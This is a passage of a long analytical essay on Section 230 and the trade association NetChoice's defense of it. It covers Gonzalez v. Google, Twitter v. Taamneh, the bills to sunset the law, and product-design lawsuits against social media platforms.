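# NetChoice's defense of Section 230 and platform liability shields

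## What Section 230 says and why NetChoice defends it

NetChoice is a trade association of online businesses in Washington, D.C., that lobbies lawmakers and sues states over internet regulation. It dates from 2001. Its members as of January 2026 include Amazon, Meta, Netflix, Snap, X, PayPal, Airbnb, eBay and Etsy, and it reported revenue of $22.6 million for 2024. AI developers belong to it too: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is on the roster, and Meta and Amazon train large models of their own. Some of NetChoice's money goes to allies. The Intercept reported in April 2024 that the association had given more than $800,000 to organizations that later filed amicus briefs on its side in several lawsuits. (An amicus brief, or "friend of the court" brief, comes from someone who is not a party to the case but wants to influence the ruling.)

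Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a 1996 US law under which an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not the site. Many of NetChoice's members depend on what other people post, so the association has a commercial interest in keeping the law as it is. People with no stake in its members' profits also make some of the arguments NetChoice uses to defend the law.

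### The Prodigy ruling

Two early online services, CompuServe and Prodigy, hosted forums where customers could write what they liked. In 1991 a federal court in New York found CompuServe not liable for defamatory material on its system, reasoning that the company had no chance to review the material before it went up. Prodigy worked differently. It announced rules of civility for its message boards and sometimes enforced them. When an unknown user wrote that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed securities fraud, the firm sued Prodigy, and in May 1995 a New York trial court ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that the moderation made Prodigy answerable for its users' posts. (The user had a point. The firm's founder, Jordan Belfort, later became a convicted securities fraudster and the subject of *The Wolf of Wall Street*.)

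Anyone running an online service would conclude from the two rulings that it was safer not to moderate at all. Chris Cox, then a Republican congressman from California, read about the Prodigy case in the *Wall Street Journal* and started drafting a bill. In *The PACT Act and Section 230*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Cox (2020) recalled fearing that every site would adopt an "anything goes" policy to escape liability. He recruited Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who then sat in the House, and in August 1995 the House approved their proposal 420 to 4. Congress put it in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 alongside a Senate ban on indecent material online, which the two men had meant their bill to replace. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions a year later, and Section 230 remained in force.

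### The text

Section 230's title in the U.S. Code is *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, which describes its second half better than its more famous first half. The first half, subsection (c)(1), forbids treating an online service, or a user of one, as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." The statute calls each protected website, app or access provider an "interactive computer service."

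Under subsection (c)(2), a service owes no damages for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable," even if the Constitution protects that material. Nor does it owe damages for supplying filtering tools to others. This is the part of Section 230 that most directly reverses the lesson of the Prodigy case.

Whether (c)(1) protects a service then depends on who counts as an "information content provider." The definition covers anyone responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing a piece of content. A service can itself meet that definition for some content, and (c)(1) does not protect it from liability for that content.

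Section 230 does not impair the enforcement of federal criminal law, and it does not affect intellectual property law, so a copyright owner can still sue a site for infringement. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking that allows some civil suits by victims and some state prosecutions. Section 230 otherwise overrides state laws that conflict with it, which is important because defamation and negligence are mostly matters of state law.

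### One false post

Suppose a user of a neighborhood forum falsely writes that a named roofer takes deposits and never does the work. The roofer can sue the user if he can identify the user. He cannot get damages from the forum, because his claim would treat it as the publisher of someone else's words. This is true even if he complained and the forum ignored him, because the text contains no condition about notice. If the forum deletes the post and the user sues, (c)(2) is meant to protect the deletion.

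Now suppose a moderator on the forum's staff adds the false headline "Local roofer convicted of fraud" above the post. The forum wrote those words, so it is the information content provider for them, and the roofer can sue it over the headline.

Most disputes fall between hosting content and writing it, and for these many courts use the material contribution test. A service loses protection if it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Fixing a user's spelling does not count, but deleting the "not" from "he did not keep my deposit" does, because the edit makes the sentence libelous.

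The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how courts have applied the test. In a case about Roommates.com, a site for finding people to share a home with, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) treated parts of the site differently. Section 230 protected an open text box where users described the roommate they wanted, even if some users wrote discriminatory things in it. It did not protect the site's search and email systems, because the company had designed them to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, Google kept its protection even though its software had removed spaces and changed fonts in a search result that allegedly defamed a man. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, the court denied protection to a site that had paid researchers to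 obtain confidential telephone records and then sold them.

Cox reads the statute more strictly against websites than some of these rulings do. In his 2020 testimony, he called "in part" and "development of" the most important words in the law. He said that a platform that reviews and edits a user's material loses its immunity unless it was editing to restrict objectionable content. On that reading, one could at least argue that Google's reformatting forfeited its immunity. Cox has also said that the law does not shield AI chatbots. The Supreme Court has not settled the test. It decided its two 2023 cases, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, without interpreting the statute.

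A defendant that loses Section 230 protection could still win the case. The roofer would get the chance to prove his claim, but he would have to show that the headline was false and that it met the other requirements of defamation.

### NetChoice's case for the law

NetChoice's argument begins with scale. *30 Years of 230*, its 2026 anniversary essay, puts the number of social media users at 5.7 billion and calls policing their interactions "logistically impossible." Cox told the Senate that a service liable for all of them would have to either restrict what users can post, perhaps to nothing, or go back to "anything goes."

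Section 230 also reduces the cost of defending against lawsuits, even those that would fail, because a judge can often dismiss a claim about a user's post on the complaint alone, before the expensive exchange of documents and testimony. (The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2026 on the separate question of whether the law also confers immunity from suit, a right not to go through a lawsuit at all.) Amy Bos, NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, warned in March 2026 of "predatory litigation" and said that without the law only the largest corporations could afford the risk of hosting public discussion.

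The argument that repeal would hurt smaller competitors most is slightly odd coming from an association whose members include Amazon and Meta, but Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar of platform regulation and former Google lawyer, made the same argument to the Senate. Her example was Veoh, a video site much like YouTube, which won its lawsuit but went bankrupt in the process. Veoh's case was about copyright, which Section 230 does not cover, so it is good evidence of what a winning defense can cost a small company but only indirect evidence about Section 230.

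NetChoice has lately put more weight on a political argument. A second essay in its *30 Years of 230* series argues that broad liability for vaguely defined "harms" gives officials leverage over lawful speech, because a site facing ruinous damages will delete content before checking whether it needs to. The essay cites the European Union's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, and groups the proposed US Kids Online Safety Act with them. The worry about over-deletion has some support. Keller testified that platforms already receive huge numbers of false demands under US copyright law and the Digital Services Act, and have strong incentives simply to comply.

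### Cox's two roles

Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, sat on NetChoice's board by 2020. He disclosed this in his July 2020 testimony and said that the views he gave were his own.

A more direct fight followed two months later. President Trump had signed an executive order on content moderation, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, had then petitioned the Federal Communications Commission to write rules interpreting Section 230. The proposed rules would have required websites to publish detailed moderation criteria and to give users who complained about a removal an explanation and a chance to respond. Cox and Wyden (2020), in *Reply Comments of Co-Authors of Section 230*, told the commission that it had no power to write such rules. They cited the statute's stated policy of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation"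 and Cox's 1995 warning to the House against a "Federal Computer Commission." They wrote that new duties of this kind would require new legislation. President Biden revoked the executive order in May 2021.

Cox and Wyden filed the comments as co-authors of the law, and NetChoice was not a party to them. NetChoice posted the comments on its website under Cox's name, with his title given as "Member of the Board of Directors." One of the two main witnesses to what Congress intended therefore also helped govern an association with a large stake in that question. This doesn't make their account of 1995 wrong, and Wyden, who signed the same document, is not on NetChoice's board.

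In the comments, Cox and Wyden also reject as an "urban legend" the common belief that Section 230 was a favor to an infant industry and has outlived its purpose. They say the problem was that no site could monitor everything its users wrote, and that this has become harder as the internet has grown. They seem right about the mechanism, but the critics did not make the idea up. In his own floor speech, which the comments reproduce, Cox said of the new technology, "We want to help it along this time."

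### The bills to end it

For several years, lawmakers have proposed setting a date for Section 230 to expire. When Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, proposed ending the protections by 2023, NetChoice objected to repeal "under procedural duress," and its general counsel, Carl Szabo, said startups need to be able to predict what they will be liable for. In 2024, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Commerce Committee drafted another proposal to end the law on a set date.

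The current version is the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which Graham introduced in December 2025 with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and eight other senators. The ten sponsors are split evenly between the parties. The bill would repeal the entire section two years after enactment. Some sponsors want to use the delay to pressure companies into negotiating. In the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), Richard Blumenthal describes the measure as a demand that companies negotiate reforms or lose their immunity. The Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025) presents a House bill from the same week as a way to curb censorship by Big Tech. Supporters of ending the law disagree about whether platforms should remove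 more content or less, which may help explain why they haven't agreed on what should follow it.

The strongest case for repeal starts with the people whom the law turns away. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, collects such cases. Its *Sunset Section 230 Introduced* describes a girl of 12 whom a convicted predator groomed through Snapchat into producing sexual images, and another victim whom a stranger from Instagram trafficked for a year. The trafficker got 40 years in prison, but the group writes that Instagram "evades liability." Parents of dead teenagers attended the anniversary hearing that Lima-Strong (2026) published in *Transcript*. Their lawyer, Matthew Bergman, asked only that technology companies owe the same duty of reasonable care as every other company. Senator Amy Klobuchar has likewise said that people can sue over an injury from "nearly any other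 product."

Klobuchar's "nearly" is needed, since Congress also gave gun makers a liability shield in 2005. But her comparison has force, because a newspaper can be liable for printing a libelous letter to the editor but not for the same words in a reader's comment on its website. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued at the hearing that judges might have worked out sensible rules for platforms case by case if Section 230 had not fixed the rules before anyone understood the issues.

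Defenders reply that there is no double standard. Cox and Wyden say that every business remains liable for its own conduct online and off, and that the law only protects websites from liability for other people's illegal acts. That is a good answer to the charge that the law excuses a company's own wrongdoing, but a weaker one to the roofer whose complaint the forum ignored. Offline, a bookseller who knows that a book is libelous can be liable for continuing to sell it, and Section 230 has no equivalent rule.

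Keller gives a stronger reply, that much of what people find harmful online is speech the First Amendment protects, so repeal would give no one a winning claim over it. Repeal would instead lead platforms to remove anything risky or stop checking what users post. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute told the same hearing that true accusations would disappear along with false ones. Both are open to changing the law, and Farid Johnson would make its protection conditional on privacy, transparency and interoperability (letting users take their data and contacts to a rival service). NetChoice is less flexible. Its 2026 essay treats attempts to "weaken" the law as the same kind of threat as attempts to repeal it. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called that general attitude, that any reform would be catastrophic, "preposterous."

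Compromise on early dismissal seems especially hard because the same quick dismissal that keeps a small forum running also ends a family's case before anyone has to hand over documents.

Efforts to repeal Section 230 have not succeeded so far. At the March 2026 hearing, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and once favored total repeal, said he feared repeal would lead platforms to censor more, and senators of both parties largely agreed that it was the wrong course. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported in the spring that the Graham-Durbin bill had not reached the floor, and PolicySoup's tracker page, *Sunset Section 230 Act*, still listed it in Cruz's committee in July. The statute's text in PolicyRisk's *Protection for Private Blocking and Screening of Offensive Material*, current to September 23, 2026, shows no amendment since 2018. *Senators still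 see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that senators still hoped in November to attach online-safety legislation to the annual defense bill, but that category is much broader than repeal. The sunset bills expire with this Congress in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

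## The 2023 Supreme Court cases: Gonzalez v. Google and Twitter v. Taamneh

In October 2022 the Supreme Court agreed to hear two lawsuits over terrorist attacks. The plaintiffs in one of them asked the Court to interpret Section 230(c)(1), which it had never done.

ISIS terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. One was Nohemi Gonzalez, an American aged 23, whose parents and brothers sued Google, the owner of YouTube. In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS, Abdulkadir Masharipov, killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Among them was Nawras Alassaf, a Jordanian citizen according to SCOTUSblog. His family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, and the case took the name of one relative, Mehier Taamneh. (Twitter, now X, and Facebook's owner, Meta, are both NetChoice members.)

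The families sued under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets US nationals recover three times their losses when international terrorism injures them. In 2016 Congress extended liability to anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance." The families said that ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit and spread propaganda, that the companies knew this and removed too little, and that algorithms had recommended ISIS videos to the people most likely to want them. They also accused Google of sharing advertising revenue with ISIS. Neither family said that a company had wanted the attacks.

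### Two similar suits, two different questions

The complaints were nearly the same, but the trial courts dismissed them for different reasons. In *Gonzalez*, the judge held that Section 230 barred all the claims except those about revenue sharing, which failed for other reasons. In *Taamneh*, the judge held that the family's allegations did not amount to aiding and abetting, and so did not consider Section 230.

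The Ninth Circuit then decided both appeals in a single 2021 opinion. It ruled against the Gonzalez family, mostly because of Section 230. It let the Taamneh family's case go ahead because the judges thought the companies' general knowledge of ISIS's activity was enough for an aiding-and-abetting claim, and they did not consider whether Section 230 would have blocked it. The Gonzalez family asked the Supreme Court to decide whether Section 230 protects recommendations, and Twitter asked it to decide whether the Taamneh family had a valid claim at all.

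Google won in the Ninth Circuit, but two of the three judges doubted the position that NetChoice would soon defend. Judge Marsha Berzon joined the majority only because she thought the court's earlier rulings required it, and wrote that she would otherwise not count promoting or recommending content as publishing. Judge Ronald Gould dissented on the same point.

### "Personalization, not recommendation"

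NetChoice filed its *Gonzalez* brief on January 19, 2023, with the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Digital Media Association, the Information Technology Industry Council, the Interactive Advertising Bureau and TechNet. The docket in CertPool's *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al. v. Google LLC* lists nearly 50 amicus briefs after Google's own brief, including ones from Microsoft, Reddit and Wikipedia's parent foundation. NetChoice also published a guide to its allies' arguments, *Summaries of Amicus Briefs in support of Google in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023).

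The six associations began by describing how people once found web pages through directories that sorted sites into categories. As the web outgrew the directories, services turned to software that ranks material automatically. On this account, YouTube's "Up next" sidebar serves the same purpose as the old directories, but for a vastly larger collection and using some information about the viewer.

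The associations then described how a service builds a feed. It gathers material that might suit a user, filters out what it does not want to show, and ranks the rest by its likely relevance to that user. No employee has to watch a video and decide that it deserves an audience. CCIA (2023) summed this up as "a question of personalization, not recommendation."

The associations ended their argument with the statute's text. Section 230 protects an "interactive computer service," a term that includes any "access software provider." Subsection (f)(4) defines such a provider by what its tools do, including "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," "organize" and "reorganize." The associations argued that algorithms already performed these functions in 1996 and that Congress wrote them into the law. NetChoice said in its announcement of the brief that the text "explicitly immunizes these functions."

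That overstates it. The verbs are in a definition of who can claim protection. The immunity is in (c)(1), and being the right kind of service is only one of its conditions. Suppose a law said that no pharmacist shall be liable for a doctor's mistake in a prescription, and defined a pharmacist as someone who counts, labels and dispenses medicine. Labeling would be part of the definition, but the law would not protect a pharmacist from a claim that he put the wrong label on a bottle.

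The US government accepted part of a better version of this argument. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Vacatur* says it would make little sense for Congress to include companies whose tools organize content and then strip them of protection for organizing it. It concludes that YouTube does not become a co-developer of an ISIS video by sorting or displaying it. NetChoice could extend this reasoning and argue that if organizing is part of what a protected service does, a plaintiff shouldn't be able to avoid the law by suing over the organizing instead of the video. But NetChoice would still need a separate argument that a claim about organizing treats the service as the *publisher* of what it organized, because the list of verbs can't establish that.

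### The government's reply

In Gonzalez, the government argued that some claims about how a service organizes content do not treat the service as a publisher. It said a claim does so only if the service would have had to block or remove content to avoid liability. Under this reading, Section 230 protected YouTube from liability for hosting ISIS videos, even if it knew about them. It did not protect YouTube's "own conduct and its own communications," which the government said included recommendations.

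Its lawyers started with an easy case. If YouTube put an ISIS video on someone's homepage with the message "You should watch this," YouTube would be the message's author. They then argued that the sidebar conveys the same thing without words. They drew on Robert Katzmann, a judge who had partly dissented in a similar case against Facebook and had written that, by making such a suggestion, the platform tells a user it thinks "you, specifically" will like the content.

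Calling the process personalization does not answer this and may help the other side, because the more a selection depends on one person's viewing history, the more it resembles a message to that person. A directory that is the same for everyone conveys much less about what any particular reader would enjoy.

Other supporters of Google argued nearly the opposite of what NetChoice did. MediaPost's *Google Draws Support In Battle At Supreme Court Over Recommendations* quotes a brief by the Center for Democracy and Technology and a group of technologists, who said that recommending is "functionally indistinguishable" from selecting and ranking items for display. They wrote that even listing items by date is a way of recommending recent ones.

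The technologists' argument is the sounder defense because it does not depend on what the process is called, and it puts pressure on the government to explain which ways of ordering a page would remain safe from liability.

The government answered that a platform could lose protection for recommending a video without losing it for hosting the video. A court would have to analyze the claim as if YouTube had recommended a video on another company's site. Suppose the neighborhood forum's software puts the false post about the roofer at the top of a neighbor's feed because she has been reading about gutters. The roofer still could not sue the forum for hosting the post. He could sue over its placement, but the implied message, "you may be interested in this," is not libelous, so he would probably lose. The forum might spend a good deal more on its defense before he lost, and NetChoice worries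 about that cost.

Section 230 protects users as well as services, so users could also lose protection if recommending is separate from publishing. At the oral argument in February 2023, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this issue by asking about someone who likes or retweets another person's post.

### The family's changing case

The Gonzalez family's arguments changed during the case. The R Street Institute, a think tank that joined a brief on Google's side, accused the family of using two "mutually incompatible" theories. By the time of the Supreme Court briefs, the family was arguing that YouTube stops acting as an interactive computer service when it shows people videos they did not request. It also argued that YouTube helps to create content when it generates web addresses for videos or notifies users about new ones.

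The government rejected all of this, but on the first point the verbs NetChoice cites are a good answer, because "pick," "choose" and "display" don't require a user to ask first. So the definition can settle whether YouTube is a protected kind of service, but not whether a given claim treats it as a publisher.

The justices did not seem eager to settle that either. Elena Kagan said they were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet" and wondered whether the question belonged to Congress. Neil Gorsuch used the "pick, choose" language in a remark about AI that matters more to the later dispute over chatbots.

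### The brief by Wyden and Cox

Wyden and Cox filed their own brief supporting Google, arguing that Section 230 protects targeted recommendations as much as other ways of curating and presenting content. They said that today's recommendation systems descend from the curation Congress knew about in 1996, and that Congress wrote the law in general terms to cover later technology.

They reached NetChoice's result without having to deny that YouTube recommends videos. Their position also fits Cox's strict reading of "development" in his 2020 testimony, since an algorithm that places a video in a sidebar doesn't edit it. The brief is limited as evidence of what Congress meant because it is a recollection written decades later, and nobody in 1996 had to decide whether a feed built around one person's habits was a form of publishing.

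### The Taamneh brief

NetChoice had already filed a brief in Twitter v. Taamneh in December 2022, again with CCIA and several other trade associations. Section 230 was not at issue there, so the brief addressed what it means to knowingly help a terrorist. The groups argued that content moderation has limits because services receive enormous amounts of material, wrongdoers adapt to each new rule, and some bad posts will stay up until someone sees them. They concluded that a service that misses a post has not knowingly helped the person who wrote it.

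NetChoice's *SCOTUS Should Uphold Critical Liability Protections for Online Speech* gives two figures from the brief. Websites, apps and other services removed more than 3 billion pieces of spam in six months of 2020, and human reviewers and AI together removed about 90% of harmful content before anyone saw it. These are industry figures, and the announcement names no source for them. The first covers spam, a different problem from terrorist recruitment. The second is hard to interpret without knowing how anyone counted the harmful content that the services never found.

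On the day of the argument, in *Critical Liability Protections for Online Speech Should Be Maintained*, NetChoice's lawyer Chris Marchese said that no service could screen every post perfectly, and that liability for the misses would discourage companies from hosting users' posts at all. That is a fair point about accidental misses, but the families made the more serious allegation that the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their services and had not tried hard enough to stop it.

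The Knight Institute's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* describes a brief in which the institute, the American Civil Liberties Union and others proposed that a platform should be liable only if it actually knew that a specific post gave substantial assistance to a terrorist act.

### A unanimous ruling on aiding and abetting

The Court decided both cases on May 18, 2023. Clarence Thomas, who had suggested in 2020 that lower courts were reading Section 230 too broadly, wrote the *Taamneh* opinion for all nine justices.

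Congress had told courts to look to *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. The burglar's partner had kept the books for his stolen goods for years, and an appeals court held her liable for the killing even though she was not there. The court set three requirements for aiding and abetting. The person being helped must commit a wrong that causes injury, and the helper must be generally aware of playing a role in illegal activity and must knowingly and substantially assist the wrong.

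According to the official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court found that the family had met the first two elements of its aiding-and-abetting claim. The Court accepted, for the purposes of the complaint, that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's enterprise. NetChoice's announcement had described them more favorably, as third parties that "neither knew of nor participated in any crimes."

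The family lost on the third requirement. The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so that a weak showing of one required a stronger showing of the other, and it found little of either. It looked for "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the attack, but the family did not allege that ISIS had planned the Reina attack on the platforms or that the companies had given ISIS special treatment. The complaint mostly alleged a failure to act, and the family could not identify a legal duty to cut off customers who used a service for illegal purposes. The Court reasoned that if such a failure created liability, a phone company or an email provider could be liable for any crime it knew its customers were committing.

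The algorithms did not change the result. The Court called them part of the infrastructure through which all content passes, and noted that the parties had presented them as "agnostic" about the content. The revenue-sharing claim against Google failed because the family had not said how much money was involved, how many accounts Google had approved or what the videos showed.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court did not adopt the Knight Institute's rule about specific posts. It said that a helper need not know every detail of a plan, and that someone whose role in an illegal enterprise is systematic enough can be liable for everything the enterprise does. Justice Thomas's opinion also left room for a claim against a platform that consciously and selectively promoted a particular terrorist group's content.

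Justice Thomas's reasoning fits awkwardly with NetChoice's brief. NetChoice had described companies that work hard to keep terrorists out and sometimes fail, while Thomas described companies with a "largely indifferent" relationship to most of their users and little or no screening before upload. He counted their passivity in their favor. His reasoning also differs from NetChoice's argument in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which defended curation as the platforms' own expression.

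Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion but wrote separately to stress that it was narrow, a point that the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* also highlights. She noted that both cases were at an early stage and that the Court's description of the platforms and their algorithms came from these particular complaints. Different allegations or a fuller record could lead to a different result.

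### What happened to Section 230

In a three-page, unsigned opinion in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the Gonzalez family's aiding-and-abetting claims were materially identical to those it had just rejected in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, and that the family had not challenged the Ninth Circuit's rulings on revenue sharing. Because little or nothing seemed to remain of the complaint, the Court declined to decide how Section 230 applied to it. The Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back.

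NetChoice's side benefited considerably from the two decisions. Its members avoided a ruling that recommendations fall outside Section 230, a position two Ninth Circuit judges and the federal government had favored. The Court also unanimously adopted a demanding standard for aiding-and-abetting liability. Because Justice Thomas based that standard on general common law, companies could cite it in cases unrelated to terrorism.

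It is unclear how much credit NetChoice can take for the result. The Court adopted none of NetChoice's argument about organizing content, and the government, which opposed Google on Section 230, had supported Twitter in *Taamneh*. Google even lost a favorable ruling when the Court vacated the judgment, though the older Ninth Circuit precedents that had bound Judge Berzon remained in force.

Senator Ron Wyden said in his office's *Wyden Statement on Gonzalez v. Google and Twitter v. Taamneh Opinions* that most suits that Section 230 blocks would fail anyway, under the First Amendment or for lack of proof. That suggests the law stops few victims from winning, but it also makes the law seem less necessary. Twitter won without Section 230, on the complaint alone, before any exchange of documents.

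Not every defendant could expect to win without Section 230, as Twitter did in *Taamneh*. Aiding and abetting requires a guilty state of mind, while negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care. A plaintiff who accused a platform of designing its own product carelessly would not have to meet the *Taamneh* standard, and the Court had left open whether Section 230 would bar the claim.

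## Lawsuits over algorithms and product design since 2023

Since 2023, lawsuits against platforms have shifted from harmful content to harmful product design. In a product-design claim, the plaintiff argues that the harm came from how a service works, such as its endless scrolling or weak age checks, rather than from what users posted. Thousands of individuals and school districts, along with nearly every state, have sued social media companies on this theory, mostly over teenagers who they say became addicted.

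### How a design claim avoids Section 230

The approach predates the Supreme Court's two terrorism cases. The parents of boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued Snap, saying that a Snapchat filter showing how fast a user was moving encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 did not bar the suit. Snap could have removed the filter without reading or deleting anything its users posted, so the parents were suing it as a product maker rather than a publisher.

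The Ninth Circuit still looks at what a company would have to do to avoid liability. If it would have to monitor what users post, Section 230 bars the claim. A claim that Instagram should have checked a child's age has a good chance of surviving, because an age check works the same way whatever is on the site.

Endless scrolling is harder to classify. Meta could add a stopping point to Instagram's feed without reviewing any posts. But the feed consists of other people's posts, and deciding how many of them to show looks a lot like publishing. It is also hard to separate the harm caused by the scrolling from the harm caused by the posts, since people keep scrolling to see more posts.

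In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, California, considered the features one at a time. She held that Section 230 barred injured users' claims over the endless feed and the lack of default time limits, but not their claims over weak parental controls and age checks.

The Nevada Supreme Court applied a different rule in the state's case against TikTok. As Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) recounts, the court held in 2025 that Section 230 bars claims about the content of videos but not claims about "content-neutral design features." Under that rule, a plaintiff can sue over endless scrolling. This simple rule seems to leave out much of what publishers do. For example, a newspaper that prints forty letters instead of ten has made a content-neutral decision, but it is still acting as a publisher.

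The same court ruled against Snap in February 2026. In *Catching Up on Some Social Media Addiction Rulings*, the law professor Eric Goldman compared the opinion to a student's exam answer that would earn a B- or C+.

### NetChoice's two descriptions of a feed

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case NetChoice brought, now complicates its defense of Section 230. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could moderate posts. NetChoice and CCIA sued, arguing that choosing and ordering posts is a platform's own expression, much as choosing articles is a newspaper's. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that the First Amendment protects the curation of feeds such as Facebook's.

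The Florida case is still going. *facial challenge*, a page of Techdirt blog posts by Masnick and Gellis, reports that the trial judge recently refused to rule for either side without a trial.

Eight weeks after *Moody*, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, relied on the decision in ruling against TikTok. Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's "For You" page showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge," in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She died after trying it, and her mother sued. The trial court dismissed the case under Section 230.

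In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit over the death of Nylah Anderson, to whom TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video. The court reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230, so Section 230 does not protect it. The court added that the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

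NetChoice had persuaded the Supreme Court that feeds can be the platforms' speech, and a plaintiff then used that success to get around Section 230, the law NetChoice defends.

The usual reply is that a publisher of other people's words also makes expressive choices. A newspaper that puts a reader's letter on the front page expresses a view about the letter's importance, but the reader still wrote it. On this account, the First Amendment question is whether the newspaper's choice is expressive, and the Section 230 question is who provided the words that did the harm. Meta calls the two protections "mutually reinforcing" in its petition.

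I find no contradiction there that would justify the Third Circuit's inference.

 

Congress passed Section 230 to overturn a ruling that had penalized Prodigy for making expressive choices. If a service lost its protection whenever it made such a choice, Section 230 would protect only services that made none.

The Fourth Circuit ruled for the platform in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The plaintiff was the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of nine people whom the white supremacist Dylann Roof murdered at a Charleston church in 2015. She argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize Roof by showing him racist material. The court held that arranging and displaying other people's posts is part of publishing them, even when an algorithm does it.

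The reply is weaker against the government's narrower point in *Gonzalez*, that a recommendation to one particular person can carry a message of its own. It also fits poorly with NetChoice's brief in that case, which called YouTube's sidebar "personalization, not recommendation." The *Moody* majority did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online. The more a feed reflects the platform's own judgment rather than what each user seems to want, the easier it is to call the feed the platform's expression, but the more persuasive *Anderson* becomes. NetChoice can claim both First Amendment protection and Section 230 immunity for feeds, but pressing one claim hard weakens the other.

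Even where *Anderson* applies, a platform keeps its First Amendment defense. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court considered suits by families of people killed by a gunman at a Buffalo supermarket. The court described Section 230 and the First Amendment together as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" in the platforms' favor, and ordered the claims dismissed.

Nevada's high court reached the opposite conclusion, holding that neither defense applied to the features the state challenged. In its petition, Meta argues that the court treated the features as Meta's own editorial choices under Section 230 but as not expressive enough under the First Amendment, and that "both cannot be right." Both could be right, however, if a feature such as autoplay is neither someone else's content nor a message from Meta.

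### The casino-games and choking-video briefs

NetChoice has also defended Section 230 in disputes that have little to do with teenagers' feeds. People who lost money on "Vegas-style" games sued Google, Meta and Apple as co-conspirators in illegal gambling. The companies had offered the games and processed the payments for them. In 2022 the trial judge, Edward Davila, held that Section 230 protected the companies for hosting the games but not for processing the payments.

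NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, filed briefs in the Ninth Circuit seeking dismissal of every claim. They called payment processing "a distinction without a difference," because the players were still complaining about games that outside developers made. They also argued that the players' theory would force app stores to monitor large amounts of third-party content, and that weakening protection for curation would hurt developers and users outside the political mainstream.

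The monitoring argument is the best of these. Apple would have to work out which games were illegal gambling before it could refuse payments for them. But it could refuse to sell virtual chips in a game without removing the game. A company that takes a share of each sale is also doing more than displaying someone else's product. In September 2025 Judge Davila again held that processing payments was not publishing, and he let most of the claims continue.

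In *Bogard v. Alphabet*, parents sued Google and TikTok for failing to remove dangerous material, including videos of people choking themselves. The trial court dismissed the suit under Section 230, and NetChoice, CCIA and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, urged the appeals court to uphold the dismissal. According to MediaPost's *Tech Groups Back Google, TikTok In Battle Over 'Choking' Videos* (2026), they argued that "no moderation system can satisfy everyone." The appeal was pending in July 2026.

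The videos in *Bogard* resemble the one that Nylah Anderson saw, but the parents' complaint is about a failure to take them down. Removing videos is a publisher's job even on the narrow reading that the government proposed in *Gonzalez*. The line from the brief is less persuasive as a response to these parents, because they were not asking for a system that would satisfy everyone, and removing a video that teaches children to strangle themselves is an easy decision. NetChoice's stronger argument is that Section 230 applies whether or not the platform made a good decision.

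### No appeal before trial

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *California v. Meta*, which concerned when a company can appeal, not whether Section 230 covers its features. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed some claims by states, school districts and local governments and let others proceed. Meta and TikTok wanted the appeals court to review her decision before any trial.

A party in federal court normally cannot appeal until the case ends. The collateral order doctrine allows an immediate appeal from a few kinds of rulings, including some that deny immunity from suit, because a trial would destroy that immunity. By contrast, an appeal after the trial can correct a ruling that wrongly denies a defense to liability. Meta argued that Section 230 provides both immunity from suit and a defense to liability.

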